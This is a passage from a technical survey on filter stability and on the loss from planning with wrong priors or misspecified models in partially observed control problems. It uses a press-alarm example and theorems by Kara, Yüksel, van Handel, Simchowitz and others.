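| 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.96 | stable |
| 0.2 | 0 / 1 | 1.20 | no verdict |
| 0 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.60 | no verdict |

The beliefs actually draw together in all five cases, provided the wrong prior excludes neither mode, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It also favors less informative sensors. With a switching probability of 0.1, replacing the good alarm with a poor one changes the result from "no verdict" to "stable". A perfect alarm fails the test in the fourth row, although both agents would know the mode exactly after every reading. McDonald and Yüksel acknowledge this bias and trace it to a loose step in their proof that ignores the information in the observations. The test therefore counts only the switching as correcting the prior and treats the sensor as interference that must not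 be too large. If the mode is fixed, $D(M)$ is zero, so $\alpha$ is at least 1 for any sensor and the test can never give a verdict.

The first row of the table follows from comparing the two agents' log-odds. The Bayes correction leaves the gap between them unchanged, so only the prediction step changes it. Direct calculation shows that when the switching probability $H$ is below one half, each prediction multiplies the gap by at most $1-2H$, which is 0.8 here. Priors of 0.1 and 0.001 start 4.71 apart in log-odds. After 20 cycles the gap is at most 0.054, and the two probabilities differ by less than 0.014, regardless of what the alarm did.

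The Hilbert metric extends this idea to more than two modes. It compares the largest and smallest ratios between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same mode, and with two modes it equals the gap in log-odds. Methods of this kind usually require a mixing condition on the switching model. Chigansky and Liptser report that the filter is stable regardless of the sensor if every switching probability is positive. They weaken this requirement to one row of positive probabilities when the process settles into a long-run distribution with positive weight on every state.

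Chigansky and Liptser use an example from Kaijser to show that a process can forget its starting state and still have an unstable filter. A hidden process moves around a circle of four numbered states, and at each step it stays put or advances by one, with equal probability. In the long run it is equally likely to be in any state, wherever it started. The observer sees, without error, whether the current state's number is odd or even.

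A change between odd and even means the process has advanced, so the observer can count its moves exactly. But the observer can never tell from the readings whether the process started in state 1 or state 3. If one agent assigns these starts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns 0.1 and 0.9, each agent keeps its two probabilities forever and only shifts them to the next states in the cycle when the process advances.

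If the readings were slightly unreliable, the observer would gradually lose count and the disagreement would fade. Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser proved in *Asymptotic stability of the Wonham filter for ergodic and nonergodic signals* that, in continuous time with noisy observations, the filter is always stable if the finite-state hidden process forgets its start.

### When the observations reveal the mode

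If the mode never changes, correcting a wrong prior depends on whether the observations can identify the mode. In *Observability and nonlinear filtering*, van Handel (2007) calls a model observable if no two different priors produce the same probability distribution over observation records. He proves that in an observable model, beliefs computed from a wrong prior merge with those computed from the correct one, provided the wrong prior does not exclude the truth. The proof does not assume that the hidden process's dependence on its starting state fades over time. His theorems are in continuous time, but he notes that the main results carry over to discrete time.

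In a finite model, beliefs can merge even without observability. Van Handel calls a model detectable if it is observable or if any differences between priors that the observations cannot reveal fade as the hidden process evolves. He shows that, with finitely many states and noisy observations, beliefs merge for every such wrong prior exactly when the model is detectable.

To see that detectability is necessary, suppose two priors produce the same distribution over records, but their forecasts of the hidden state stay apart. Each agent's belief depends only on the record, so the average belief of the agent with the wrong prior is the same whichever prior generated the data. That average equals the forecast from the wrong prior, while the average correct belief equals the forecast from the true one. Since these averages stay apart, the beliefs must too. For example, if an alarm sounds half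 the time in both modes of a fixed press, every reading leaves the belief at the prior.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, state that filter stability is equivalent to detectability for finite models, without mentioning noise. The equivalence can fail when there is no noise, as in the four-state circle, which is detectable but has an unstable filter.

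Van Handel's theorem does not say how long the correction takes. Golowich and colleagues provide a rate under a stricter condition on single readings. They require a number $\gamma>0$ such that, for any two beliefs, the distance between the resulting distributions of the next observation is at least $\gamma$ times the distance between the beliefs. They place no condition on how the hidden state changes, so their theorem covers fixed modes and the permanent faults of the earlier press example. If the wrong prior is uniform over $S$ states, the expected total variation distance after $t$ steps is at most

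$$\tfrac{S}{2}\,(1-\gamma^4)^t .$$

For the press alarm, $\gamma$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bound falls by about 13% per cycle, to 0.062 after 20 cycles. The true expected distance is lower. If the mode is fixed, the true prior is 0.1 and the wrong prior is 0.5, direct calculation shows that it is at most $0.4\times0.8^t$, which is below 0.005 after 20 cycles.

The true prior in this theorem can be any distribution, including one that gives probability 1 to the press being faulty. In that case the correct belief stays at 1, and the theorem bounds the probability that an agent starting from one half still gives to the normal mode. The same holds with the modes exchanged, so the theorem describes correction in each mode separately as well as on average. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result for a wide range of wrong priors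 besides the uniform one.

The condition on single readings is demanding and can fail even when all the modes differ. Suppose a fixed press has three modes, in which the alarm sounds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. An equal mixture of the two extreme modes gives an alarm with probability 0.5, the same as the middle mode, so $\gamma$ is zero. Golowich and colleagues point out that their condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states. Here the alarm has two possible readings, but the press has three modes.

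Even so, the long-run frequency of alarms identifies the mode, so the model is observable in van Handel's sense. Grouping the readings in pairs restores the condition. A pair can contain zero, one or two alarms, and the mixture produces two with probability 0.34, compared with 0.25 in the middle mode. Pairing works because the mode stays the same within each pair.

### When the agent's actions affect what it sees

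The results so far cover an agent that only observes. In a control problem, actions can affect the hidden state and can depend on the whole record. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, call a filter universally stable if beliefs merge under every policy. McDonald and Yüksel's test extends to this case if one calculates $D(M)$ separately for each action and uses the smallest value. If the resulting $\alpha$ is below 1, the expected total variation distance between the beliefs is at most $\alpha^n$ after $n$ steps, whatever the policy. If even one action freezes the mode, as switching the press off does, the smallest value of $D(M)$ is zero and the test is inconclusive.

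Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, use this kind of stability to justify basing a controller's decisions on a limited window of recent observations and actions. They show that under the exponential condition, the loss from discarding older observations and actions shrinks exponentially with the length of the window.

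Informative observations can also give universal stability. The condition in Kara and Yüksel's review is that the matrix of observation probabilities has rank equal to the number of hidden states, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The two-mode press alarm meets this condition, so the agent's forecasts of the next state merge under any policy.

All these results compare beliefs computed from the same record of actions and observations. An agent with the correct prior might have acted differently and made different observations, and the theorems do not measure how much the wrong prior hurt performance in the meantime. They also assume that the action does not change the observation model. When it does, as with many real actions, a wrong prior can prevent the agent from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it.

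Suppose the controller chooses between two speeds on a press with a fixed mode. Full speed earns 2 units per cycle, but on a faulty press each cycle also has a 1% chance of an accident that loses 500 units, an average loss of 5 units per cycle. Slow speed earns 1 unit per cycle and is safe in both modes, but the vibration is then too weak to trigger the alarm, even if the press is faulty. For simplicity, assume that the controller learns only from the alarm and that work continues after an accident.

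If the belief in a fault is $p$, full speed earns $2-5p$ on average. A controller that looks only one cycle ahead therefore runs the press slowly whenever $p$ is above 0.2. With a prior of 0.3, it starts slowly, detects no sound, and still has a belief of 0.3 a year later. If only one press in a hundred is faulty, the other 99 each lose a unit per cycle for as long as they run. The controller always predicts silence correctly, so the theorem on merging predictions holds, but it does not ensure that the wrong prior is corrected.

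A better prior does not entirely prevent this. With a prior of 0.1, the controller starts at full speed, but one net alarm raises its belief to 0.31, and it then slows down and stops learning. This eventually happens to a quarter of normal presses, by the gambler's ruin formula.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild analysed an early example in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A seller does not know how well a product would sell at each of two prices and learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that even a seller who maximises expected discounted profit has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever. The seller stops experimenting when another experiment would cost more than the seller expects to gain from it.

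The obvious remedy is deliberate probing, in which the agent sometimes chooses an action for the information it provides. The controller with a prior of 0.3 could run five test cycles at full speed and then choose the speed according to whether most readings were quiet. About 94% of normal presses and 6% of faulty ones would pass. Under the controller's prior, the test loses 2.5 units in expectation and gains about 0.59 units in each later cycle, so the gains exceed the loss after five more cycles. A POMDP policy that plans further ahead accounts for this trade-off and does not need a separate rule for probing.

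But the value of a test under such a policy depends on the prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 0.99. Even one test cycle has an expected loss of 3.96 units from the possible fault, while the expected gain from discovering that the press is normal is at most 0.01 units per cycle. With fewer than 396 cycles left, the best policy under this prior never tests, even if almost every press is normal.

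Which wrong priors persist depends on which action hides the evidence. In this example, a controller that overestimates the probability of a fault keeps its wrong prior, while one that underestimates it runs at full speed, detects the alarm and corrects its estimate. The pattern reverses if the noise of full-speed running masks the alarm. A controller with a prior of 0.001 on a fault would then keep a faulty press at full speed indefinitely.

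A designer can require the agent to keep probing regardless of its beliefs. Control theorists call a similar requirement persistence of excitation. Kara and Yüksel's review describes a bound for finite-memory policies that depends on this condition and also requires the optimal policy to keep some randomness in its actions. On the press with the silent slow speed, continued probing means repeatedly taking the risk that slow running avoids. Five test cycles give a faulty press a 4.9% chance of an accident. If one press in a hundred is faulty, the tests add only about 0.05 percentage points to the average accident probability, but they violate a 1% limit that applies in every mode. To meet that limit, the designer needs a safer source of information, such as stopping production and dismantling the press.

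## Bounds on the harm done by planning with a wrong prior

Even when observations eventually correct a wrong prior, the agent may act badly in the meantime. Suppose a designer computes the best policy for an assumed prior $b'$, and the agent follows it in an environment whose mode is drawn from the true prior $b$. The loss is the policy's expected cost under $b$ minus the lowest expected cost achievable under $b$. The main bounds on this loss assume that only the prior is wrong, and that the agent's switching and observation models are correct.

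### A bound that holds for any sensor

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, proved a general bound for discounted costs. Each step costs between 0 and $C$, and a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1. The discounted total can never exceed $C/(1-\beta)$, which is $100C$ when $\beta$ is 0.99. The bound is

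$$\text{loss}\le \frac{4\,d(b,b')\,C}{1-\beta}.$$

They write a 2 in place of the 4, because their total variation distance omits the factor of one half.

The proof begins with a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $J_e(\pi)$ be its expected total cost if the environment starts in mode $e$. The prior only supplies the weights in the average $J(b,\pi)=\sum_e b(e)J_e(\pi)$. Replacing $b$ by $b'$ therefore changes the cost of $\pi$ by at most

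$$\Delta=\sum_e|b(e)-b'(e)|\,\frac{C}{1-\beta}=\frac{2\,d(b,b')\,C}{1-\beta}.$$

Now let $\pi'$ be the best policy for the assumed prior and $\pi^*$ the best for the true one. Under $b'$, the policy $\pi'$ costs no more than $\pi^*$, so

$$J(b,\pi')\le J(b',\pi')+\Delta\le J(b',\pi^*)+\Delta\le J(b,\pi^*)+2\Delta .$$

One can halve the bound because costs are never negative. The positive differences between $b$ and $b'$ add up to $d$, and so do the negative ones in absolute value, so the cost of a fixed policy changes by at most $dC/(1-\beta)$. The loss is therefore at most $2dC/(1-\beta)$.

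The proof uses no property of the sensor or the switching model. It also holds when actions hide evidence or the assumed prior excludes the true mode, two cases where the theorems on filter stability may not apply. But the bound can be very loose.

Suppose the press has one setting for normal presses and another for faulty ones, and the wrong setting costs 1 unit per cycle. The mode is fixed, the controller reads the alarm before each choice, and the alarm works equally well on both settings. Under any prior, the best policy is to choose the setting for the more probable mode. If one press in ten is faulty, a controller with the right prior switches to the setting for faulty presses at two net alarms, while one that assumes a fault probability of 0.001 waits for five. With a discount factor of 0.99, direct calculation gives expected total costs of 0.400 and 0.755 units, so the wrong prior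 adds 0.355 units. The theorem's bound on this loss is 39.6 units, or 19.8 after halving.

The two controllers choose different actions only when the net number of alarms is two, three or four, which lasts about five cycles on a faulty press. The bound doesn't take the alarm into account, so it must also hold for cases where the controllers disagree forever.

Such a disagreement occurs if the alarm is broken, the true probability of a fault is 0.401, and the controller assumes 0.501. The controller then uses the faulty setting forever, at an average cost of 0.599 per cycle instead of 0.401. The discounted loss is 19.8 units, and the halved bound for this error of 0.1 is 20. So no bound that depends only on $d$, $C$ and $\beta$ can be much tighter than the halved bound.

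### Priors that are close in a weaker sense

The bound shrinks to zero with the total variation distance between the priors. For a continuous hidden quantity, an assumed prior can approach the true one in a weaker sense while the total variation distance stays large. Kara and Yüksel show that the loss need not vanish in that case.

One of their examples uses a quantiser, a sensor that reports only which of several ranges a quantity falls in. Suppose the hidden quantity is a bearing's wear, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gauge shows only whether the wear is at least one half. The controller chooses a correction, and its loss is the squared difference between the correction and the wear.

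In reality, half the bearings have a wear of exactly 1/2 and half have a wear of 1, so the gauge always reads "high". The best correction is 3/4, which has an expected cost of 1/16. The designer instead assumes that the lower value is $1/2-1/n$ for some large $n$. Under her prior the gauge separates the two kinds of bearing perfectly, so her policy applies a correction of 1 whenever the gauge reads "high", and she expects a cost of zero. Because the gauge always reads "high", the policy always applies 1. Half the bearings incur a cost of 1/4, so the expected cost is 1/8, twice the minimum. This is true for every $n$, however close the assumed wear is to the true one.

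The total variation distance between the two priors is also one half for every $n$, because the designer is wrong about which values are possible and the priors place half their probability on different values. The example therefore doesn't contradict the bound. It cannot arise with a fixed finite list of modes, because a prior on such a list can approach the true one only if the probability of each mode approaches its true value, and the total variation distance then goes to zero.

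A second example from Kara and Yüksel shows that a prior can be nearly right about the probability of every fixed range and still cause a loss. The hidden quantity is uniform between 0 and 1, but the assumed prior divides the interval into narrow stripes and puts all its probability on alternate stripes. The sensor transmits the exact value half the time and a random number otherwise. When a reading falls in a stripe with zero assumed probability, the controller ignores it as random, so it discards half of the correct readings however narrow the stripes are. As the stripes become narrower, the controller's expected squared error approaches 2/27, about 19% above the 1/16 achievable with the correct prior.

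Both failures require a sensor whose readings change abruptly with the hidden quantity. A sensor is continuous in total variation if a small enough change in the hidden quantity changes the distribution of readings by an arbitrarily small amount in total variation. The quantiser violates this at one half, where the reading changes from certainly "low" to certainly "high". Kara and Yüksel prove that if the sensor is continuous in total variation, the cost is bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is compact, then the loss from a single decision goes to zero even if the priors converge only in the weaker sense. For repeated decisions with discounting, they also require the distribution of the next state to vary continuously with the present state and action. The theorems do not give a rate at which the loss goes to zero.

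Random noise in a gauge is often enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose the gauge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the wear before comparing it with one half. A policy designed for a lower value of 0.49 then costs 0.04172 when the true value is 0.5, compared with 0.04167 for the best policy. (Both are below 1/16, because the half-worn bearings now sometimes read "low", which distinguishes them from the others.)

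The type of convergence matters when a designer estimates the prior from data. If wear varies continuously, a prior estimated from a finite sample puts all its probability on finitely many values, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1 at any sample size. Kara and Yüksel show that the policy computed from the estimated prior still becomes optimal as the sample grows, if the sensor and the other parts of the model meet the continuity conditions. With a finite list of modes, the sample proportions converge in total variation without any such condition. For example, if one press in ten is faulty and the designer dismantles 900 presses, her estimate of the fault rate has a standard error of 0.01. With only two modes, faulty and sound, this is also the typical total variation distance between the estimated and true priors.

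### Rare accidents and the ratio bound

An additive bound limits the difference between two costs, which is of little use when the cost is the probability of a rare accident. The argument above applies if the first accident has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of zero, without discounting. The total cost is then at most 1, so for any fixed policy the accident probability changes by at most $d(b,b')$ when the prior changes from $b$ to $b'$.

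In the earlier alarm example, the designer assumed a fault probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 and promised an accident risk of 0.00008, but the actual risk was 0.0080. The additive bound on the change in risk is 0.099, more than a thousand times the promised risk.

A ratio works better here. If the assumed prior gives every possible mode a positive probability and $p_e$ is the accident probability in mode $e$, then

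$$\sum_e b(e)\,p_e=\sum_e\frac{b(e)}{b'(e)}\,b'(e)\,p_e\le\Big(\max_e\frac{b(e)}{b'(e)}\Big)\sum_e b'(e)\,p_e .$$

The true risk is at most the risk computed under the assumed prior times the largest ratio of true to assumed mode probability. In the alarm example, this ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the bound equals the actual risk of 0.0080 because all the risk lies in the mode with the largest ratio.

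The difference matters when the designer has a risk limit to meet. Suppose she must keep the risk below 0.001 and the promised risk is 0.00008. With the additive bound, she can approve the design only if she is sure that at most 0.19% of presses are faulty. With the ratio bound, she can allow up to about 1.25%, which is the fault rate at which this policy actually reaches the limit. She doesn't need to know the true prior, only an upper limit on the fault rate.

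The inequality holds for any policy, sensor and length of operation. When the true prior gives probability 1 to mode $e$, it reduces to the bound $p_e\le\delta/b(e)$, which turns a guarantee averaged over modes into one for a single mode.

The ratio bound is loose when the risk is similar in all modes. In the first example of average and every-mode guarantees, daily inspection had an accident probability of 0.7% on a normal press and 1% on a faulty one. With an assumed fault probability of 0.01, the promised risk is 0.703%. If the true probability is 0.10, the ratio bound allows ten times that, or about 7%, but the actual risk is only 0.73%. A designer who knows the risk in each mode doesn't need either bound, because she can recalculate the average for any prior she thinks plausible. The bounds are useful when she has only the average, for example from a simulation that drew its modes from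 the assumed prior.

The ratio can be infinite even when the total variation distance is small. Suppose one press in a thousand is faulty and the designer estimates this proportion from a sample of 900. The sample has a 41% chance of containing no faulty press, in which case she estimates the proportion as zero. Her prior is then 0.001 from the true one in total variation, but the ratio for a fault is infinite, so the bound gives no protection. If she instead adds one to the count for each mode, as in Laplace's rule of succession, her estimate becomes 1/902 and the ratio is about 0.9.

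Ratios also bound the loss from choosing the wrong policy. Let $r$ be the largest ratio of true to assumed probability, and $s$ the largest ratio of assumed to true probability. The three inequalities used for Kara and Yüksel's bound become

$$J(b,\pi')\le r\,J(b',\pi')\le r\,J(b',\pi^*)\le rs\,J(b,\pi^*).$$

A policy that minimises accident risk under the assumed prior therefore has at most $rs$ times the lowest achievable risk. For priors of 0.1 and 0.001, $r$ is 100, $s$ is 1.11 and the product is 111. With two modes, the logarithm of this product is the gap in log-odds between the priors, here 4.71, which also determined the extra delay in the alarm example.

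### Agents that sample from their belief

Optimal policies often take too much computation to find, so many agents use simpler rules. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one mode at random from its belief at each step and takes the action that would be best in that mode. Kara and Yüksel's proof requires $\pi'$ to be the best policy under the assumed prior, so it does not apply to Thompson sampling.

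Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound for Thompson sampling and related rules. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The average reward of each action stays fixed but is unknown, so the list of average rewards plays the part of a fixed mode. The agent makes $H$ choices, and in any mode the best and worst actions differ by at most $B$ in average reward. The expected total reward of Thompson sampling with the wrong prior then differs from its reward with the right prior by at most

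$$2H^2\,d(b,b')\,B .$$

One factor of $H$ arises because the wrong prior can change the agent's choice at each of the $H$ steps. Given the same record, the choices under the two priors differ in total variation by at most the distance between the two beliefs. An observation can increase this distance, as in McDonald and Yüksel's three-state example, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that its average at every step is at most $2d$, twice its initial value. After $H$ steps, the probability of any event, including an accident, therefore differs by at most $2Hd$ between the two versions of the agent. The second factor of $H$ arises because a different choice early on can reduce the reward by up to $B$ at every step.

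The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is uninformative for long tasks. With $B=1$ and a prior error of $d=0.01$, it allows a loss of 2 units over 10 steps. Over 50 steps it allows 50 units, which is the most the agent could lose with any prior. The bound for a policy that is optimal for the wrong prior grows only linearly. Kara and Yüksel's argument, applied to $H$ undiscounted steps, shows that such a policy loses at most $2HdB$ relative to the optimal policy for the true prior, which is 0.2 units over 10 steps and 1 unit over 50.

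The $H^2$ factor is unavoidable for Thompson sampling in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which, with average rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is close to $H^2d/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. The construction requires many more actions than steps and a prior error much smaller than $1/H$.

A simple example shows how such a loss can arise. Among thousands of slot machines, one pays 1 unit per play and the others pay nothing, except for a guide machine that pays a tiny amount identifying the winning machine. In a rare mode, which has probability $d$, the guide machine pays 1 unit and all the others pay nothing. Thompson sampling plays the guide machine only when it draws the rare mode, with probability about $d$ at each step. It then learns which machine to play and earns 1 unit at each remaining step, so its expected total reward over $H$ steps is about $H^2d/2$.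 If the assumed prior leaves out the rare mode, the agent never tries the guide machine and is very unlikely to find the winning one by chance. An optimal planner would play the guide machine first under either prior, so it would lose almost nothing by using the wrong one.

The result extends to any rule whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times the change in belief, with a bound $n$ times as large. Thompson sampling has $n=1$, and a version that draws $k$ modes and picks the action with the highest reward in any of them has $n=k$. Simchowitz and colleagues also analyse a rule that simulates one step ahead. With two actions and ten samples at each of its two stages, their formula gives $n=460$, so the guarantee is much weaker even though looking ahead may improve performance. Some rules have no such guarantee. For example, an agent that picks a particular action whenever its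 prior gives that action any probability of being best can change its behaviour completely after an arbitrarily small change in the prior.

They contrast their bound with the usual view that a prior needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the true environment. That may be enough in the long run, but a news site recommending articles to a new visitor may have only a few attempts before the visitor leaves. A site with many visitors can estimate the prior from earlier ones. In the settings they analyse, estimating the prior to within error $d$ takes a number of earlier tasks proportional to $1/d^2$. If the length of each task doubles, the error must fall by a factor of four to keep the bound on the loss constant, which takes sixteen times as many earlier tasks.

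Although the main proofs concern bandits, Simchowitz and colleagues report that the bounds hold almost unchanged for POMDPs. They also tested their methods in simulations.

### What filter stability adds

The bounds so far do not account for the possibility that observations may correct the prior. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2022) accounts for it by dividing the loss into three parts at some step $n$.

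The first part is the extra loss during the first $n$ steps, when the controller may choose worse actions because of the wrong prior. The second is the loss due to the state those actions have left the system in. For example, if one press in a thousand is faulty and the controller assumes one in ten, it shuts down about 62 of every 999 normal presses, and even perfect decisions from then on could not restart them. The third is the loss from later mistakes caused by a belief that is still wrong. Filter stability makes the third part shrink as $n$ grows, but does not by itself remove the other two.

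Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, give a condition that also controls the second part. For a finite list of modes, it requires

$$\kappa=(1-D(M))\,(3-2D(O))<1,$$

where $D(M)$ and $D(O)$ are the Dobrushin coefficients of the switching and observation models. This is at least as strict as the earlier stability test, $\alpha=(1-D(M))(2-D(O))<1$. The coefficient $\alpha$ compares two beliefs computed from the same record. The coefficient $\kappa$ compares what happens after two different starting beliefs when each is correct and produces its own observations.

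Together, the two coefficients give a better discounted bound. When $\kappa<1$, changing the current belief by a distance $d$ changes the lowest achievable cost by at most $Cd/(1-\beta\kappa)$, instead of $Cd/(1-\beta)$. An action chosen with a belief that is wrong by $d_t$ therefore adds at most $2Cd_t/(1-\beta\kappa)$ to the expected cost from step $t$ onwards. If the first action comes before the first observation and the assumed prior does not exclude the truth, $d_t$ averages at most $\alpha^t d$. Adding up over all steps gives

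$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2\,d\,C}{(1-\beta\alpha)(1-\beta\kappa)} .$$

Suppose the press changes mode with probability 0.3 per cycle in each direction and has the usual alarm. Then $D(M)$ is 0.6, $D(O)$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.64 and $\kappa$ is 0.88. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new bound is about $42dC$, compared with $200dC$ for the halved version of Kara and Yüksel's bound. As the discount factor approaches 1, the new bound stays below $47dC$, while the older one grows without limit.

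The improvement is even greater for the long-run average cost per step, because the costs of any finite number of early steps don't affect the average. McDonald and Yüksel conclude that a wrong prior causes no loss if the filter is stable and the lowest achievable average cost is the same for every prior. Demirci and colleagues prove that this minimum is the same for every prior when $\kappa<1$ and the model meets some continuity conditions, which hold automatically when there are finitely many modes and actions. A policy that is optimal for the wrong prior is then also optimal for the true one.

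This is a weak safety guarantee, because events that happen only finitely many times don't affect a long-run average. A controller could cause a fatal accident in its first week and still have an optimal average cost. The guarantee also never applies when the mode is fixed, because $D(M)$ is then zero and $\kappa$ is at least 1.

With a fixed mode, the loss can remain large if the agent's actions prevent it from observing evidence about the mode. For example, suppose the earlier press has a silent slow speed, and the agent assumes a fault probability of 0.99 and uses a discount factor of 0.99. The best policy under that prior never tests full speed, so it earns 1 unit per cycle, a discounted total of 100. If only one press in a hundred is faulty, running at full speed throughout would earn 195 on average. The loss is therefore at least 95 units, and no later observation reduces it.

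## Theorems on errors in the switching model, the sensor model and the list of modes

The agent uses its prior once, but it uses its switching and observation models at every update. If the mode is fixed, a wrong prior shifts the log-odds by a constant. A wrong observation model changes every term in the sum of log-likelihood ratios, so the error can grow with the number of readings.

Suppose the controller assumes that the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 on a normal press and 0.8 on a faulty one, but the true rates are 0.4 and 0.6. Each alarm should multiply the odds of a fault by 1.5, but the controller multiplies them by 4. After ten net alarms, it has raised the odds about a millionfold instead of about 58-fold. With a prior of 0.1, it shuts the press down after two net alarms instead of the six that the true rates require. By the gambler's ruin formula, it therefore shuts down 44%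 of normal presses instead of 9%.

### Errors that fade as new ones arrive

If the mode can switch, old errors in the belief gradually shrink. Suppose the press changes mode with probability 0.1 per cycle in each direction, and the controller uses 0.101. Each prediction multiplies the existing gap between the controller's log-odds and the correct ones by at most 0.8, as in the earlier stability calculation, and adds at most 0.011. If the prior is right, the gap never exceeds about 0.011/(1 − 0.8) = 0.055, so the belief is always within 0.014 of the correct one. More generally, if each update multiplies the old error by at most $K<1$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, the total stays below $\varepsilon/(1-K)$.

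Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, describe this reasoning as the standard one in discrete time. It does not carry over directly to continuous time, where there are no separate updates to count. They prove a corresponding result for a finite-state hidden process observed continuously through noise. At every time, the mean squared error in the belief is at most

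$$C_1\,(\text{prior error})+C_2\,(\text{sensor error})+C_3\,(\text{switching error}),$$

and in the long run the first term drops out. The bound applies to the square of the belief error, so a sensor error a hundred times smaller guarantees a typical belief error only ten times smaller.

The theorem applies only if every mode can switch directly to every other in both the true and the assumed model, which excludes fixed modes and permanent faults. Its constants may also grow without limit as the switching rates approach zero, so it is of little use for a press that switches modes once in a million cycles.

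### Comparing the belief dynamics of two models

Control also requires knowing how model errors affect costs. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, first consider a single belief update. Because the next observation is random, a model gives a probability distribution over the next belief for each current belief and action. They compare the distributions given by the true and assumed models.

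For a finite list of modes, let $d_M$ be the largest total variation distance between corresponding rows of the two switching models, and let $d_O$ be the same for the observation models. Let $\Delta$ be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of the next belief. This is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the beliefs in one distribution to produce the other, at the worst current belief and action. The bound is

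$$\Delta\le 3\,(d_M+d_O).$$

They omit the factor of one half in total variation, so their constant is 3/2. A wrong model changes the probability of each observation, which contributes at most $d_M+d_O$, and the belief that follows each observation, which contributes at most $2(d_M+d_O)$.

The bound can be three times as large as the distance it limits. Suppose the mode is fixed, the current belief is one half, and the alarm gives the wrong reading 20% of the time in either mode. The next belief is 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. If the controller assumes an error rate of 25%, it predicts 0.75 or 0.25 instead. Both $d_O$ and the distance between the predictions are 0.05, while the bound is 0.15.

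The ratio is higher if the model is wrong about the type of mistake the alarm makes. Suppose the true alarm never sounds on a normal press but misses 5% of faults, and the controller assumes that it never misses a fault but sounds on 5% of normal cycles. $d_O$ is again 0.05, but the distance between the predictions is 0.09. As the error shrinks, the ratio approaches 2, so no constant below 2 would work for sensor errors. For switching errors, the constant must be at least 1, because if a sensor reveals the mode exactly, the next belief always assigns probability 1 to one mode, and the distance between the predictions equals $d_M$.

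The sensor error also has to be measured in total variation. Demirci and colleagues consider a sensor whose reading is uniform between 0 and 1 in both modes, so it carries no information. The assumed model divides the interval into narrow stripes and assigns alternate stripes to the two modes. As the stripes become narrower, the probability the assumed model gives to any fixed range of readings approaches the true probability. But a controller using the assumed model still treats each reading as proof of one mode. If the modes are equally likely, then after its first reading the controller is certain of the wrong mode half the time. Comparing the assumed model with coarse histograms of real readings would not reveal this error.

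### Policy transfer and misspecified models

Demirci and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a policy designed for the wrong model. In policy transfer, the controller updates its belief with the true model and uses the wrong model only to choose actions. This can happen when the true model is known but too complicated to plan with. In the misspecified case, the controller uses the wrong model both to update its belief and to choose actions, which is unavoidable if it has no other model.

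Suppose each step costs between 0 and $C$. The coefficient $\kappa=(1-D(M))(3-2D(O))$, which earlier helped to bound the loss from a wrong prior, applies here to the true model, and $\kappa'$ is the same coefficient for the assumed one. Write $L=C/(1-\beta\kappa)$ and $L'=C/(1-\beta\kappa')$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor and both denominators are positive. With policy transfer and a correct prior,

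$$\text{loss}\le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(L+L')\,\Delta .$$

In the misspecified case, the bound has a second term for the errors in the belief:

$$\frac{C+(1+\beta\kappa)L'}{1-\beta\kappa}\Big[(3-2D(O))\,d+\varepsilon_0+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\varepsilon\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the error in the prior, $\varepsilon_0\le 2d_O$ is the error from the first reading, and $\varepsilon\le 2d_M+3d_O$ is the error that each later update adds. The proof compares the cost of each action with that of the best action under the true model. One part of the difference would remain even if the belief were correct, because the policy was designed for the wrong model. The other part is proportional to the error in the belief. On average, that error shrinks by a factor of $\kappa$ at each step, but the next update adds $\varepsilon$.

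The factor $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 99 when $\beta$ is 0.99, multiplies $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ but not $d$. In effect, a wrong model adds to the controller's loss at every step, rather than only once as a wrong prior does.

The long-run average cost separates the two kinds of error completely. If $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ are both below 1, the loss per step is at most $(L+L')\Delta$ with policy transfer, where $L$ and $L'$ now use $\beta=1$. The misspecified case adds

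$$\frac{C+(1+\kappa)L'}{1-\kappa}\,\varepsilon .$$

Neither bound contains the prior, as in the earlier result for a wrong prior alone. When $\kappa$ is 1, the effect of the prior can last forever. For example, if the mode is fixed and the alarm is broken, the lowest average cost can depend on the true prior.

These bounds can be far above the actual loss. Suppose the mode of the two-setting press switches with probability 0.3 in each direction, and the wrong setting loses 1 unit per cycle. If the controller assumes a probability of 0.31, the bound on the average loss is 0.43 units per cycle with policy transfer and 2.5 units in the misspecified case, although no policy can lose more than 1. The actual loss is zero in both cases, because the correct and the wrong model both lead the controller to follow the latest reading. The odds carried over between cycles never exceed 7 to 3 in favour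 of either mode, and each reading changes them by a factor of 4. The bounds prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to the model error, but a designer could not use them to certify this press.

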